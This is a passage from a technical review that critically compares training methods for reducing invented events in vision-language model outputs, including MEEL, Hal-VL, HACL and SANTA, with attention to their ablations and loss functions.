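ChatGPT then wrote events that might come before or after the seed, using the seed sentence and an InstructBLIP caption without access to the picture. The forward events were results, later events and things the participants intended to bring about. The backward events were causes, earlier events and events whose participants intended the seed event. The procedure ran for three steps in each direction and kept two new events for each event from the previous step, which gave 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 events each way.

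The prompt includes the caption only in the first step, and after that ChatGPT sees only the text of the previous event, so 12 of the 14 events in each direction are only indirectly connected to the picture. The prompt also asks for rich common-sense knowledge and allows the new events to have different subjects. For a picture of a woman carrying a bicycle up some stairs, ChatGPT might write that she arrives at her apartment out of breath, then that she complains to a neighbour, and then that the neighbour offers her space in a garage. The story is reasonable, but nothing in the picture supports the neighbour's offer. That event can still become a correct answer here, even though it would count as invented in a description of the picture.

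Results from Tao and colleagues are consistent with this concern. The model's average score rose as they extended the graphs from one step to three, then fell at four. Tao and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's events become less relevant the further they are from the seed.

To turn a distant event into a training question, the method uses a set of rules to derive the event's relation to the seed from the chain of relations between them. For instance, if one event comes after the seed and a second event results from the first, the second is labeled a result of the seed. This can label an event as a result of the seed when it only happened later. If it starts raining after the woman has carried her bicycle upstairs, and the rain makes the street wet, the wet street is labeled a result of carrying the bicycle. ChatGPT probably doesn't often generate such unrelated events, but Tao and colleagues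 describe no check for these errors.

Finally, the method turns each event into a question, using templates that ChatGPT also wrote. An open question contains the picture, a relation such as "result" and sometimes the seed sentence. The answer is the event from the graph.

### Two wrong events and a right one

Tao and colleagues call the multiple-choice part guiding discrimination. For each correct event, they collect four wrong ones. Two are worded like the correct event. To find them, the method compares the grammatical structure and words of the correct event with those of every event in every graph, and takes the closest two that pass preset thresholds. The other two come from the correct event's own graph, but from the opposite direction in time, so a question about a result gets causes or earlier events as wrong answers. The method then draws two of the four at random. Four of the six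 possible pairs contain one wrong event of each kind, and the other two contain only one kind.

A question about the woman with the bicycle might ask for the most plausible result of "A woman carries a bicycle up the stairs" and offer these options:

- The lift in the building breaks down.
- She arrives at her apartment out of breath.
- She arrives at her office early.

The second option is correct, and a reader can tell without the picture. A broken lift might explain why she is carrying the bicycle, but carrying it would not break the lift or get her to the office early. The question doesn't test whether the model can tell carrying the bicycle from riding it. The picture would matter more if the question left out the seed sentence, as some of the open questions do, because the model would then need it to work out what she is doing.

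The picture also supports the broken lift about as well as her being out of breath. The lift is wrong only because the question asks for a result, and it would be correct if the question asked for the cause. Wrong events from the opposite direction therefore mainly teach the model the order of events. Similarly worded events come from other pictures, so they are more likely to conflict with this one, but the text alone may also make them implausible. Some could be true, since Tao and colleagues describe no check that they are false.

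The design avoids a common weakness, because a model can't do well just by telling human writing from machine writing or by learning that certain events are always wrong. ChatGPT wrote all three options, and an event that is wrong in one question can be right in another.

It also blocks a shortcut that *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2025) found in existing tests. Models that received the picture and the options but no question averaged 51.57 per cent, compared with 61.11 per cent with the question. They could often find the right option by picking the one that matched the picture. This is much harder when the wrong options are events from the opposite direction, because those events also fit the picture. But to invent fewer events, a model needs training in matching events to the picture.

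### What the loss rewards

If E is the seed sentence, I the image, R the relation, Eᵗ the correct event and D the set of three options, the training minimises

$$L = L_R + L_D$$

$$L_R = -\sum \log P(E^t \mid E, I, R), \qquad L_D = -\sum \log P(E^t \mid E, I, R, D)$$

L_R is the plain fine-tuning loss on the open questions. L_D is the same kind of loss, but the question includes the options.

Tao and colleagues liken guiding discrimination to DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The resemblance is loose because DPO's loss contains the probability of the worse answer, whereas in L_D the wrong events appear only in the question.

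Suppose a model sees the woman's picture without options and gives a probability of 0.02 to her arriving out of breath and 0.04 to her arriving early at the office. When it sees the options, it gives the right one 0.5. Training might raise that to 0.9, which would lower the loss on this question from 0.69 to 0.11. L_D doesn't include the 0.04, so that probability will fall only if what the model learns about choosing between options carries over to writing without them.

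Training with ordinary likelihood isn't necessarily a disadvantage. *DreamRealm* (2026) compares several training methods on the same data with Qwen3.5-9B. Fine-tuning with ordinary likelihood improved every score and gave the best result on AMBER, a hallucination test. DPO lowered the model's score on another test, HallusionBench.

### The ablation

The ablation compares MEEL with a version without guiding discrimination. All five tests require written answers, which Tao and colleagues scored with BERTScore, a measure of similarity to a reference answer.

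| Test | What the model has to write | Without discrimination | With discrimination | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCOPA-O | A cause or an effect | 19.63 | 26.02 | 6.39 |
| VisCa-O | A cause or an effect | 21.78 | 29.58 | 7.80 |
| VC-O (from VisualCOMET) | What came before or after, or an intention | 21.79 | 22.93 | 1.14 |
| IgSEG-O | The next event in a story | 18.83 | 19.41 | 0.58 |
| VIST | The next part of a story | 24.67 | 25.60 | 0.93 |

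The average gain is 3.4 points, and 84 per cent of it comes from VCOPA-O and VisCa-O.

Nobody counted invented events in these answers. A higher BERTScore could come from fewer invented events, better wording, or more accurate identification of causes and effects.

The pattern of gains doesn't suggest that the model learned to use the picture better. In IgSEG, and probably in VIST, the picture shows the event that the model has to write down. Better use of the picture should therefore help most on these two tests, but the model gained less than a point on each. The prompts listed by Tao and colleagues don't suggest it either. On VCOPA-O and VisCa-O, the model only has to say what caused an event or what resulted from it, and the prompts don't mention the picture, unlike those for the other three tests.

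The gains may also be uneven because VCOPA-O and VisCa-O are about causes and effects, and choosing between earlier and later events is good practice for such questions. Both explanations could be true, and Tao and colleagues report no test with the pictures removed.

They don't report repeated training runs either. The two tests with large gains also seem to be the smallest. The accuracies published for their multiple-choice versions are consistent with 330 and 159 questions, compared with 2,000 and 1,000 for VisualCOMET and IgSEG. Gains of six to eight points are probably too large to be explained by small test size alone, but the gains of about one point could easily be variation between runs.

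The version without discrimination may also have had only half as much training data. The paper gives the size of the training set as 7,470 in one place and 15,000 in another. The most likely explanation is that there were 7,470 open questions and the same number of multiple-choice ones, for a total of 14,940. If so, leaving out the multiple-choice questions halved the data, and also halved the number of training steps if the number of passes through the data stayed the same. Tao and colleagues don't mention compensating for this.

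The researchers could easily have added 7,470 more open questions, which would have used only a small fraction of the roughly 138,000 events in their 3,600 graphs. (The average of 38 events per graph is odd, because three steps in each direction should give at most 29, including the seed.) Without that comparison, the gain could come from the wrong events, the additional practice or both.

The ablation also leaves out the benchmark's four multiple-choice tests, where guiding discrimination ought to help most. The full model, MEEL, scored between 66 and 72 per cent on them. LLaVA-Lora, which has the same base model but standard fine-tuning data, scored between 45 and 46 per cent. Each question has two options, so this is worse than guessing, perhaps because LLaVA-Lora had trouble with the answer format. MEEL's training included multiple-choice questions, so the comparison can't show whether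 its higher scores came from familiarity with the format or from better reasoning about events.

In one training run of each version, adding multiple-choice questions made the model's freely written answers more like the references, especially for causes and effects. This is useful to know because getting better at choosing answers often doesn't make a model better at writing them. However, the greater similarity isn't evidence that the model invented fewer events.

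### Hal-VL and its judge

Jiang and colleagues come closer to measuring invented events with Hal-VL, their version of LLaVA 1.5 trained on true and deliberately false captions. In an example from the data for their hallucination detector, which Hal-VL's data presumably resemble, the model is given a picture of a kitchen and a caption that mentions a dishwasher, a blender and a coffee maker. It has to mark the caption as a mismatch, identify the error as an object hallucination, and rewrite the caption with the refrigerator, toaster and microwaves that are in the picture. The rewriting step is an important addition to MEEL's format because it trains the model to write a true description after rejecting a false one.

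Hal-VL's yes/no F1 of about 70 is hard to interpret because always answering yes would score 66.7. An appendix provides better evidence by comparing long descriptions from LLaVA 1.5 (84.5 tokens on average) and Hal-VL (85.5 tokens). The table shows the appendix's figures converted into shares of all the long descriptions.

| Type of error | LLaVA 1.5, COCO images | Hal-VL, COCO images | LLaVA 1.5, web images | Hal-VL, web images |
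|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 23% | 8% | 29% | 14% |
| Object | 23% | 11% | 19% | 12% |
| Relation | 7% | 8% | 5% | 8% |
| Attribute | 2% | 9% | 1% | 10% |

On these figures, the training cut the share of descriptions with an invented event by about two-thirds on COCO images and by half on web images. Hal-VL's descriptions were slightly longer, so shorter descriptions can't explain the drop. But attribute errors became several times more common. Perhaps Hal-VL replaced invented animals and people with more detail about what was in the image, and got some of that detail wrong. The judge may also have classified Hal-VL's errors differently.

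The main problem is that the judge is not independent of Hal-VL. Jiang and colleagues used Hal-VL's false captions to train a language model, LLaMA 2, to write false captions for another two million images, then trained the judge on those new captions. Hal-VL therefore learned to recognise and rewrite the same kinds of error that the judge learned to detect. The judge and Hal-VL also both started from versions of LLaVA 1.5. If both miss some other kind of invented event, Hal-VL can keep writing it and the judge will not count it.

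Human annotators could have settled this by checking a sample of the descriptions. The judge's moderate correlation with human annotators was measured on three other models, so it provides little evidence about the judge's accuracy on a model that shares the judge's training data.

Hal-VL's results on an outside test, MMHal-Bench, are weaker support than they first seem. Jiang and colleagues write that Hal-VL clearly outperforms LLaVA 1.5 on it, but the comparison in their table appears to be with the original LLaVA, a weaker model. Another table lists the same overall score (2.12) and hallucination rate (0.60) for LLaVA's answers after correction with the judge. The scores for individual question types differ between the two tables, so one pair of overall figures may be a copying error.

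Even if the reduction is real, the false captions may not have caused it. Hal-VL also trained on the correct captions for the same images. About 40 per cent of the images came from COCO and another 40 per cent from the same web collections as the test's supposedly unfamiliar images. Hal-VL improved on general tests as well, such as GQA, where its accuracy rose from 62.0 to 62.8 per cent. The paper does not compare Hal-VL with a model fine-tuned on the same images with only the correct captions.

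### Correcting a false caption or only rejecting it

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Can Hallucination Correction Improve Video-Language Alignment?*, tested whether a video model learns more from correcting a false caption than from rejecting it. In both versions of the training, the model is given a video and a caption and has to judge whether the caption is accurate. In the detection version, it answers only yes or no. In the correction version, called HACA, it has to answer "no" to a false caption and then write the true one. For example, given a false caption in which people walk off before someone else enters, the model has to write that they walk off after that person enters.

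The training data contain 115,536 combinations of a video, a description and a correction. Some false captions change actions, objects, attributes or counts, and others add plausible but unrelated details. Some of the training included a masking task, in which the researchers hid 45 per cent of the content words in a true caption and the model had to restore them.

The table gives results for Video-LLaVA. In VELOCITI, each video comes with a true and a false caption, and random guessing scores 50. SSv2-Temporal and SSv2-Events test how well the model ranks videos by how closely they match a description of an action, and a perfect score is 100.

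| Additional training | VELOCITI | SSv2-Temporal | SSv2-Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 13.8 | 7.8 |
| Detection | 62.3 | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| Detection and masking | not reported | 18.0 | 9.9 |
| Detection and written explanations | 63.2 | not reported | not reported |
| Correction | 64.8 | 19.5 | 9.1 |
| Correction and masking | 65.2 | 15.3 | 10.3 |

Zhao and colleagues report that their method beats the baselines by up to 17.9 percentage points in accuracy. That figure is the gain from correction training over no additional training, on the VELOCITI questions about how someone performed an action. Detection training on the same captions produces most of this gain, and correction adds only 1.8 points. On the VELOCITI average, correction adds 2.5 points to detection.

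Correction training consistently helped with actions. When the false caption named an action that wasn't in the video, Video-LLaVA chose correctly 68.4 per cent of the time after detection training and 72.6 per cent after correction training. VideoChat2, the second model in the study, scored 62.2 and 65.8 per cent. Correction training did not help with the order of events, where Video-LLaVA's accuracy was 57.3 per cent after detection training and 54.5 per cent after correction training. All the models remained far below people, who averaged 94.4 per cent on VELOCITI.

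Comparing correction with detection is fairer than MEEL's ablation, because both versions use the same videos and false captions. But only correction trains the model to write true captions, so it provides much more text to learn from. Masking gives the model similar practice without asking it to correct a false statement. Detection with masking did better than correction on SSv2-Events and worse on SSv2-Temporal, so it isn't clear that correcting errors helps beyond the extra writing practice.

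A VELOCITI answer counts as correct if the model gives a higher probability of "yes" to the true caption than to the false one. The model can therefore get credit even if it accepts both captions. For a video of one man angrily pushing another, the correction model gave "yes" a probability of 0.71 for the true caption and 0.64 for a false caption in which the push was gentle. It then labeled the false caption accurate.

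A model can reject a false event and still replace it with another. In the paper's opening example, a woman bends down to pick something up, and the false caption says she is standing. The correction model rejects that caption but rewrites it to say she is lying down, which is also false. Zhao and colleagues present this example as a success. They don't report how often the corrections were accurate or whether the trained models invented fewer events in their own descriptions.

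Their test with open-ended questions does show a benefit from training on written answers. GPT-3.5 graded the answers on a scale from 0 to 5. Video-LLaVA's average fell from 3.5 to 2.8 after detection training but only to 3.4 after correction training. A model trained only on one-word answers can evidently become worse at writing longer ones, and including the true caption in the training answers largely prevents this.

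### More recent training on events

In *Fostering Video Reasoning via Next-Event Prediction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared four training tasks by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,000 examples of each. In three of the tasks, the model answered multiple-choice questions, answered open questions or wrote captions about complete videos. In the fourth, it saw only the first part of a video and had to write what happened next.

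The main test, FutureBench, consists of multiple-choice questions about missing future events. The score rose from 52.6 per cent to 60.3 after multiple-choice training, to 58.8 after training on open questions and to 61.3 after training to predict the next event. On the other three tests of temporal understanding, the average score fell from 48.8 per cent to 43.5 after multiple-choice training, but stayed almost unchanged at 48.7 after training on open questions and rose to 50.9 after training to predict the next event.

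Practice at choosing events improved the model's results on FutureBench, which uses the same multiple-choice format, but made it worse at related tasks. Training it to write the next event worked at least as well on FutureBench without making it worse at those tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wrong answers, since the tasks may have used different questions, and Wang and colleagues didn't count invented events. The results are still another reason to be cautious about MEEL's approach.

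Researchers disagree about whether a model should learn to discuss the wrong options. Su and colleagues think discussing them is part of the problem in event prediction. They report that fine-tuning on more than 30,000 examples that analyse the options one by one had brought only limited gains. For their own training data, they gave a larger model the video and the correct future event and told it to explain how the video leads to that event, without mentioning the other options. People checked the explanations, and over 90 per cent passed.

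*See, Think, Learn* (2025) takes the opposite approach with multiple-choice questions about images. The model describes the image, then explains why each wrong option is wrong. It does this only for questions it has already answered correctly, and it is given the correct answer while writing the explanations. During training, it has to produce them without being given the answer. This gives the model practice in comparing options with the image, if its explanations are sound. But a model that is given the answer can justify it with a detail that isn't in the image, even for a question it previously answered correctly.

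The wording of the options can also undermine this kind of training. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model shown the options but not the question scored 34 per cent on SuperGPQA, a test created with help from language models. Guessing would score 10 per cent. For video, *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) removes the video or the question and shuffles the options to find out what a score depends on.

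*DetailVerifyBench* (2026) describes a way to make false statements harder to spot from the text alone. One language model changes facts in a true caption. A second model reads only the changed caption and tries to find the errors from inconsistencies or implausible details. The first model then revises its changes in response. The procedure was designed for a test, but it could also supply wrong events for training. In the bicycle example, it would favour a caption in which the woman wheels the bicycle up a ramp, rather than one in which she arrives at work early because she carried it upstairs.

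Some recent work trains a model to find the error within a longer text. *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* (2025) introduces 1,167 video-caption pairs in which annotators marked the false passages. Fine-tuning made a video model substantially better at finding such passages. This task is closer to checking a real description than choosing from a list is, but it still doesn't measure how many errors the model itself makes.

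*OmniVTG* (2026) trains models to find when an event happens in a video, using examples in which the model first gives a wrong answer and then corrects it. The wrong answer is a longer event from the same video that contains the right one. For example, the model might first find a woman coming home, then narrow this to the moment she lifts her bicycle. Both events happen in the video, so the model practises locating events more precisely but never has to reject one that did not happen.

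## Training pictures and text to match, with false captions as negatives

While multiple-choice training works on a model's answers, contrastive training works on the vectors that represent pictures and sentences inside the model. It moves a picture's vector closer to the vector of its true caption and further from the vectors of other captions. Researchers hope that a language model given picture vectors that match the right text will write fewer false sentences, although the contrastive loss doesn't involve generating text.

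### The contrastive loss

Take a batch of N pictures, each with its own caption. An image encoder turns picture i into a vector vᵢ, and a text encoder turns caption j into a vector tⱼ. If s is the similarity of two vectors, usually the cosine of the angle between them, the contrastive loss for picture i is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{s(v_i,\,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s(v_i,\,t_j)/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the probability of picking the true caption from all the captions in the batch. A lower temperature τ makes small differences in similarity count for more. A second loss covers the reverse task of picking the right picture for each caption, and the total is usually the average of the two. The method is efficient because, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains, every other caption in the batch acts as a wrong answer, so a single pass produces N² comparisons.

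Suppose the picture of a woman carrying a bicycle has a similarity of 0.30 with its true caption and 0.10 with each of three other captions, about zebras, a kitchen and a surfer. With τ at 0.05, the true caption contributes e⁶, or about 403, to the sum, and the other three contribute about 22 together. Now add one hard negative, "a woman rides a bicycle up the stairs", with a similarity of 0.28. It contributes about 270. The probability of picking the true caption before and after is

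$$\frac{403}{403+22} = 0.95, \qquad \frac{403}{403+22+270} = 0.58$$

Adding the hard negative raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.55. Without it, the model has almost nothing left to learn from this picture, because noticing a bicycle is enough to reject the captions about zebras, kitchens and surfers. The hard negative forces it to distinguish carrying a bicycle from riding one. The loss pushes each wrong caption away in proportion to its share of the sum, so the false caption about riding gets about 92 per cent of the push.

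### Swapped roles and reversed verbs

Contrastive training with false events is older than most current vision-language models. *CLIP-Event* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) collected 106,875 news photographs and used software to extract the main event and each participant's role from each caption. If the caption has protesters carrying an injured man on a stretcher, the method can replace the event with one that CLIP tends to confuse with it, so that the protesters arrest the man. It can also rotate the roles, so that the injured man carries the stretcher and the protesters. The arrest is a good hard negative because it could easily have happened. The rotated version is close to nonsense, so a model could reject it without looking at the photograph.

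Li and colleagues tested how well the models could recognise eight types of event in pictures without further training. CLIP had an F1 of 40.7, which rose to 42.6 after ordinary contrastive training on the same news data. Training with true and false event descriptions raised it to 44.1, and adding a loss for matching objects in the picture to participants in the text raised it to 48.1. The false descriptions therefore account for at most 1.5 points of the 7.4-point gain. On event reasoning, where the models ranked possible intentions from VisualCOMET, the four scores were 20.1, 20.9, 21.1 and 22.4, so the false descriptions added at most 0.2 points.

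In *Paxion*, Wang, Blume and colleagues (2023) made negatives for video by replacing the verb in a caption with its opposite, such as "falling" with "rising", and by playing clips backwards. Three video models easily distinguished a book from a mobile phone but mostly did little better than chance on these negatives. The researchers then trained a small extra module for each model. Training with the ordinary contrastive loss raised InternVideo's average accuracy from 51.3 to 67.7 per cent. Adding the opposite verbs and reversed clips as negatives raised it to 85.9 per cent, close to the human score of 89.0. For the other two models, the ordinary loss added only two and six points, and the new negatives added another 16 and 18.

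This is strong evidence that using other captions from the same batch as negatives doesn't teach a model much about actions. It is weaker evidence that the models came to understand actions, because the test used the same kinds of negatives as the training. A model can also recognise some backwards clips without understanding the action, just because things rise or reassemble on their own. Neither paper examined the text that models generate.

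### Hallucinated captions as negatives

*Hallucination Augmented Contrastive Learning for Multimodal Large Language Model* (HACL; Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to models that generate text. GPT-4 rewrote true captions at about the same length, adding things that were absent from the picture or inconsistent with it. Its instructions mentioned objects and attributes such as quantity, properties and location, but not actions, so any false events in these captions are incidental.

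HACL uses the language model itself to produce the vectors it compares. The picture's tokens pass through the language model, followed by a token that marks the end, and the final-layer vector at that last position represents the whole picture. Each caption passes through separately in the same way. If v is the picture's vector, t the true caption's, h the hallucinated caption's and tₖ those of the other captions, the picture's loss becomes

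$$L_v = -\log \frac{f(v,t)}{f(v,t) + f(v,h) + \sum_k f(v,t_k)}$$

where f is larger for vectors that are closer together. The researchers add this loss and its caption-to-picture counterpart to the ordinary text loss during the first stage of training, when only the connector changes. The usual fine-tuning on questions and answers follows.

They also kept a queue of 16,384 earlier examples to have more wrong captions to compare. With so many captions, the temperature becomes important. If all the captions in the queue were as easy as the one about zebras, the false caption about riding would get only about 0.2 per cent of the push at a temperature of 0.05, but nearly all of it at 0.01.

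The ablation seems to favour the hallucinated captions. LLaVA's average F1 on POPE, a yes/no test about objects, rose from 66.5 to 69.2 with ordinary contrastive training and to 78.3 with the hallucinated captions. The original LLaVA answered yes to more than 99 per cent of the questions, so it scored almost exactly what a model gets for always answering yes. HACL lowered the yes rate to 48 per cent and raised accuracy from 50 to 79 per cent, which shows that the trained model can tell present objects from absent ones. The untrained model may have had much of that ability too, but it almost never answered no.

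LLaVA 1.5 didn't have this tendency, and its F1 rose only from 86.2 to 86.3 with ordinary contrastive training and to 87.3 with hallucinated captions. This gain is uncertain because the published precision and recall imply a yes rate of about 41 to 43 per cent, but the published rate is 44 to 46. On MMHal-Bench, which has 96 questions, the hallucination rate fell from 0.52 to 0.50, a difference of about two answers.

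The HACL paper also includes plots in which the hallucinated captions move away from the true ones after training. The contrastive loss could directly move only the pictures, because captions don't pass through the connector and the language model was frozen at that stage. The captions may have moved during the later fine-tuning, which has no contrastive loss, or the change may come from reducing vectors with thousands of dimensions to two for the plot.

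When the researchers did train the language model during the contrastive stage, LLaVA 1.5's F1 on POPE fell from 87.3 to 68.9. They suspect that low-quality first-stage data combined with an additional task made the model forget what it had learned. Training the image encoder as well made almost no difference.

### Negatives from the model's own likely words

Chang and colleagues published SANTA in December 2025, and it appeared at the computer vision conference WACV in 2026. It applies contrastive training to video captions and explicitly includes actions. SANTA gets its false captions from the model being trained, because GPT-4 doesn't necessarily make the same mistakes.

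For each video, the method lists the objects and actions in the true captions and adds their synonyms and broader terms from the dictionary database WordNet. A frozen copy of the model then writes a caption without using any word on the list. If P(w) is the model's usual probability for the next token w, and O and A are the listed objects and actions, the new probability is

$$P'(w) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } w \in O \cup A \\[4pt] \dfrac{P(w)}{\sum_{u \notin O \cup A} P(u)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

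At each step, the model picks the most probable remaining token. For a video of the woman on the stairs, it might give "carries" a probability of 0.5, "rides" 0.3 and all other words together 0.2. Removing "carries" raises "rides" to 0.6, and the model uses "rides" in the false caption.

That would be an ideal negative, but the method doesn't always produce one. It also bans "bicycle", so the model has to name another object even though it recognised the bicycle. In an example from Chang and colleagues, the caption for a surfing video mentions a heap of sand, apparently in place of a wave. A model allowed to use the word "wave" would seldom make that mistake. A word can also be true but missing from the list of banned words. If the captions don't mention that the woman is wearing a helmet, "helmet" may end up in the false caption and count as an error. Chang and colleagues reduce this risk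 by using three detailed captions per video, with an average length of 318 words across the three types.

SANTA then matches videos and text at three levels. At the top level, the contrastive loss L_video pairs whole videos with whole captions. For objects, a tracking tool called Grounded-SAM2 follows each object named in the caption from frame to frame, and L_obj pairs the tracked regions with the phrases that name them. For actions, GPT-4o extracts triples such as "carry, woman, bicycle" from the caption. A small network, which starts from the one trained for Paxion, looks at the tracked woman and bicycle and produces a vector for what happens between them. L_act pairs this vector with "carry". The false captions supply hard negatives at all three levels. The full loss, with the weights that Chang and colleagues used, is

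$$L = L_g + 0.5\,L_{\text{video}} + 0.25\,(L_{\text{obj}} + L_{\text{act}})$$

where L_g is the plain fine-tuning loss on the true captions. Unlike HACL's contrastive stage, this training also updates the language model.

### What changed in the captions

Chang and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video on 42,715 videos and compared SANTA with plain fine-tuning and HACL on the same data. The table gives results for captions of a video's overall content, using the exact-matching version of HalFscore. VidHal is a multiple-choice test about objects and actions. Dream1k tests video description on films, stock footage and online clips, and its F1 score comes from a language model judge. The column of unmatched actions is calculated from the published error rate H and coverage C as C × H/(1 − H).

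| Model | Action hallucination | Action coverage | Unmatched actions per 100 reference actions | VidHal accuracy | Dream1k F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | 76.5% | 33.0% | 107 | 83.7% | 32.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 67.6% | 23.3% | 49 | 51.0% | 29.2 |
| HACL | 65.2% | 29.9% | 56 | 82.1% | 30.7 |
| SANTA | 64.5% | 32.6% | 59 | 86.1% | 32.7 |

SANTA lowered the action hallucination rate by 12.0 points, but plain fine-tuning alone lowered it by 8.9. Some of that 8.9-point drop probably reflects vocabulary, because the training and test captions both come from MiraData and a fine-tuned model learns to use the same verbs as the references. On the weighted HalFscore, which gives partial credit for related words, the rate fell from 58.4 per cent to 54.6 with plain fine-tuning and to 50.3 with SANTA. Depending on the formula, the contrastive terms contributed between a quarter and just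 over half of the reduction.

The methods compare differently on unmatched actions than on hallucination rate. Plain fine-tuning produced the fewest unmatched actions, 49 for every 100 in the reference, because the model mentioned far fewer actions overall. SANTA's captions have about ten more unmatched actions and about nine more correct ones. The contrastive terms therefore let the model mention more of what happened, slightly more accurately, but didn't reduce the number of possibly invented actions. Compared with the original model, SANTA's captions cover almost as many actions with 45 per cent fewer unmatched ones, a substantial improvement if the references are reasonably complete.

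The definition of an action is also rather broad here. The instructions for extracting actions exclude mental states and forms of "to be", but their worked examples count "wearing", a floor "marked" with lines and skyscrapers "adorned" with advertisements as actions. Some errors that don't involve inventing an event, such as mistaking a jacket for a coat, could therefore affect the action score.

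HACL improved the captions but slightly lowered accuracy on VidHal. Accuracy fell only on questions about objects, from 84.3 to 79.9 per cent, and rose on questions about actions, from 83.1 to 84.2. SANTA improved both, to 86.3 for objects and 85.8 for actions. On VideoMME, a more general multiple-choice test, every form of training lowered the score. Without subtitles, the original model scored 63.6 per cent, plain fine-tuning 45.9, HACL 59.7 and SANTA 60.6. Chang and colleagues think this is because they trained only on captions, not questions.

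Dream1k is the best check on whether the better captions depend on MiraData's style, and SANTA scored only 0.2 points higher there than the original model. SANTA did worse than the original on animation, live action and short clips, and better on stock footage and YouTube videos. On FactVC, another outside test of captions, the original model had an F1 of 37.9, plain fine-tuning 39.7, HACL 40.5 and SANTA 40.9, so most of the improvement there came from plain fine-tuning too.

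### Which part of SANTA did the work

The component ablation averages F1 scores over captions of the overall content, the main object and the background. For comparison, the last two rows of the table give the same average for plain fine-tuning and HACL.

| Training | Object F1 | Action F1 | Weighted object F1 | Weighted action F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text loss and video–caption matching | 34.8 | 25.5 | 51.1 | 29.3 |
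| With object matching added | 36.7 | 28.9 | 53.3 | 31.1 |
| With action matching added | 37.0 | 29.9 | 53.9 | 32.3 |
| With self-made false captions added | 37.9 | 30.0 | 54.8 | 32.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.8 | 25.5 | 49.2 | 26.2 |
| HACL | 36.5 | 28.5 | 52.8 | 30.5 |

The self-made false captions, which give the method its name, raised action F1 by only 0.1 points of the total 4.5-point gain, and object F1 by 0.9. Object matching seems to have helped actions most, adding 3.4 points, but there is a problem with the first row. According to its label, that model was trained with video–caption matching as well as the text loss, yet its two unweighted scores are identical to those of plain fine-tuning, while its weighted scores are higher.

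Most likely, someone copied the unweighted scores from the plain fine-tuning results. If so, the 3.4 points are the combined effect of video–caption matching and object matching, and the unweighted scores don't show how much each contributed. The weighted scores look more trustworthy. In those, video–caption matching raised the action F1 by 3.1 points over plain fine-tuning, object matching added another 1.8, action matching 1.2 and the self-made false captions 0.4. If these scores are right, almost half of the gain came from video–caption matching, the simplest component, which uses only ordinary negatives from the batch.

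Chang and colleagues also replaced the self-made false captions with ones that GPT-4o wrote from HACL's instructions. They report that the self-made captions worked better for both objects and actions, but show this only in a bar chart. This result is hard to reconcile with the ablation, in which removing the self-made captions lowered the action score by 0.1 points. GPT-4o's captions could be clearly worse for actions only if they were worse than having no false captions. That is possible, since HACL's instructions don't include making up false actions. Differences this small could also come from chance, and the researchers don't report repeated training runs for the ablation. Making the object tracker accept less certain detections had a larger effect than removing the self-made captions, lowering the action F1 from 30.0 to 29.4.

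SANTA helped less on a stronger model, Qwen2.5-VL. It raised the action F1 by 2.0 to 4.1 points across the three types of caption, but the weighted action F1 by only 0.2 to 0.8. The unweighted object F1 fell for two of the three types, for example from 44.3 to 42.1 for overall content. The Qwen2.5-VL results don't include a plain fine-tuning baseline, so it's unclear whether the contrastive terms contributed to the gains.

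### A contrastive loss on the connector

SANTA and HACL both combine several changes. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested contrastive training of the connector more directly, without false captions. They first compared the connector's output for a picture with the language model's vectors for the words of its caption. The cosine similarity was only 0.03 to 0.06, so the two were nearly unrelated. But the connector lost little information. A simple classifier recognised 71.97 per cent of ImageNet pictures from the vectors before the connector and 70.83 per cent from those after it.

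The researchers then trained LLaVA 1.5 with a contrastive loss in three ways. In two versions, they added the loss to the connector's normal training, with either a fixed or a learned weight. In the third, they trained the connector in a separate contrastive stage, which took only 12 minutes. The table shows accuracy on yes/no questions. The relation questions, such as whether a dog is standing on a table, are the closest to questions about events.

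| Training of the connector | Objects (POPE, random) | Objects (POPE, adversarial) | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.4% | 85.1% | 64.7% | 67.6% |
| Contrastive loss added, learned weight | 88.2% | 84.3% | 61.0% | 66.7% |
| Contrastive loss added, fixed weight | 88.0% | 84.5% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| Separate contrastive stage | 88.6% | 84.6% | 64.3% | 69.6% |

All three versions did slightly better when the absent objects were random and slightly worse when they were objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. The second kind of question better tests whether a model relies on the picture rather than on what usually appears together. Only the separate stage helped with relations, by two points. Jing and colleagues conclude that contrastive training of the connector hardly reduces errors about attributes and relations. The training did help with questions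 that require knowledge of famous people and places, raising accuracy on one set from 78.4 to about 84 per cent. Better matching may make it easier for the language model to connect a picture with facts it already knows, but that won't stop it from inventing events.

The same researchers trained LLaVA's image encoder with hard negatives, which GPT-4 made by adding objects to captions or removing them. Accuracy on attributes rose to 67.7 per cent, but accuracy on relations fell to 67.0. Fine-tuning on captions of selected regions, without negatives, did better on both, at 69.0 and 69.8 per cent. A model evidently learns little about how objects are related from negatives that differ only in their objects.

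### From better matching to better writing

In their survey, Huang and colleagues attribute fabricated events to weak visual grounding, meaning that the model relies too little on what is visible. Contrastive training is supposed to help by giving the language model more distinct visual inputs for carrying and riding, so that the visual evidence can outweigh the language prior.

The contrastive loss doesn't guarantee this. It compares a single vector for the whole picture or tracked region with a single vector for a text. The model generates each word from all the visual tokens and the text so far, so training can bring a picture's overall vector closer to the right caption without making "carrying" more probable than "riding" when the model generates the verb. Only the text loss, L_g, directly trains the verb prediction, and it contains no wrong verb.

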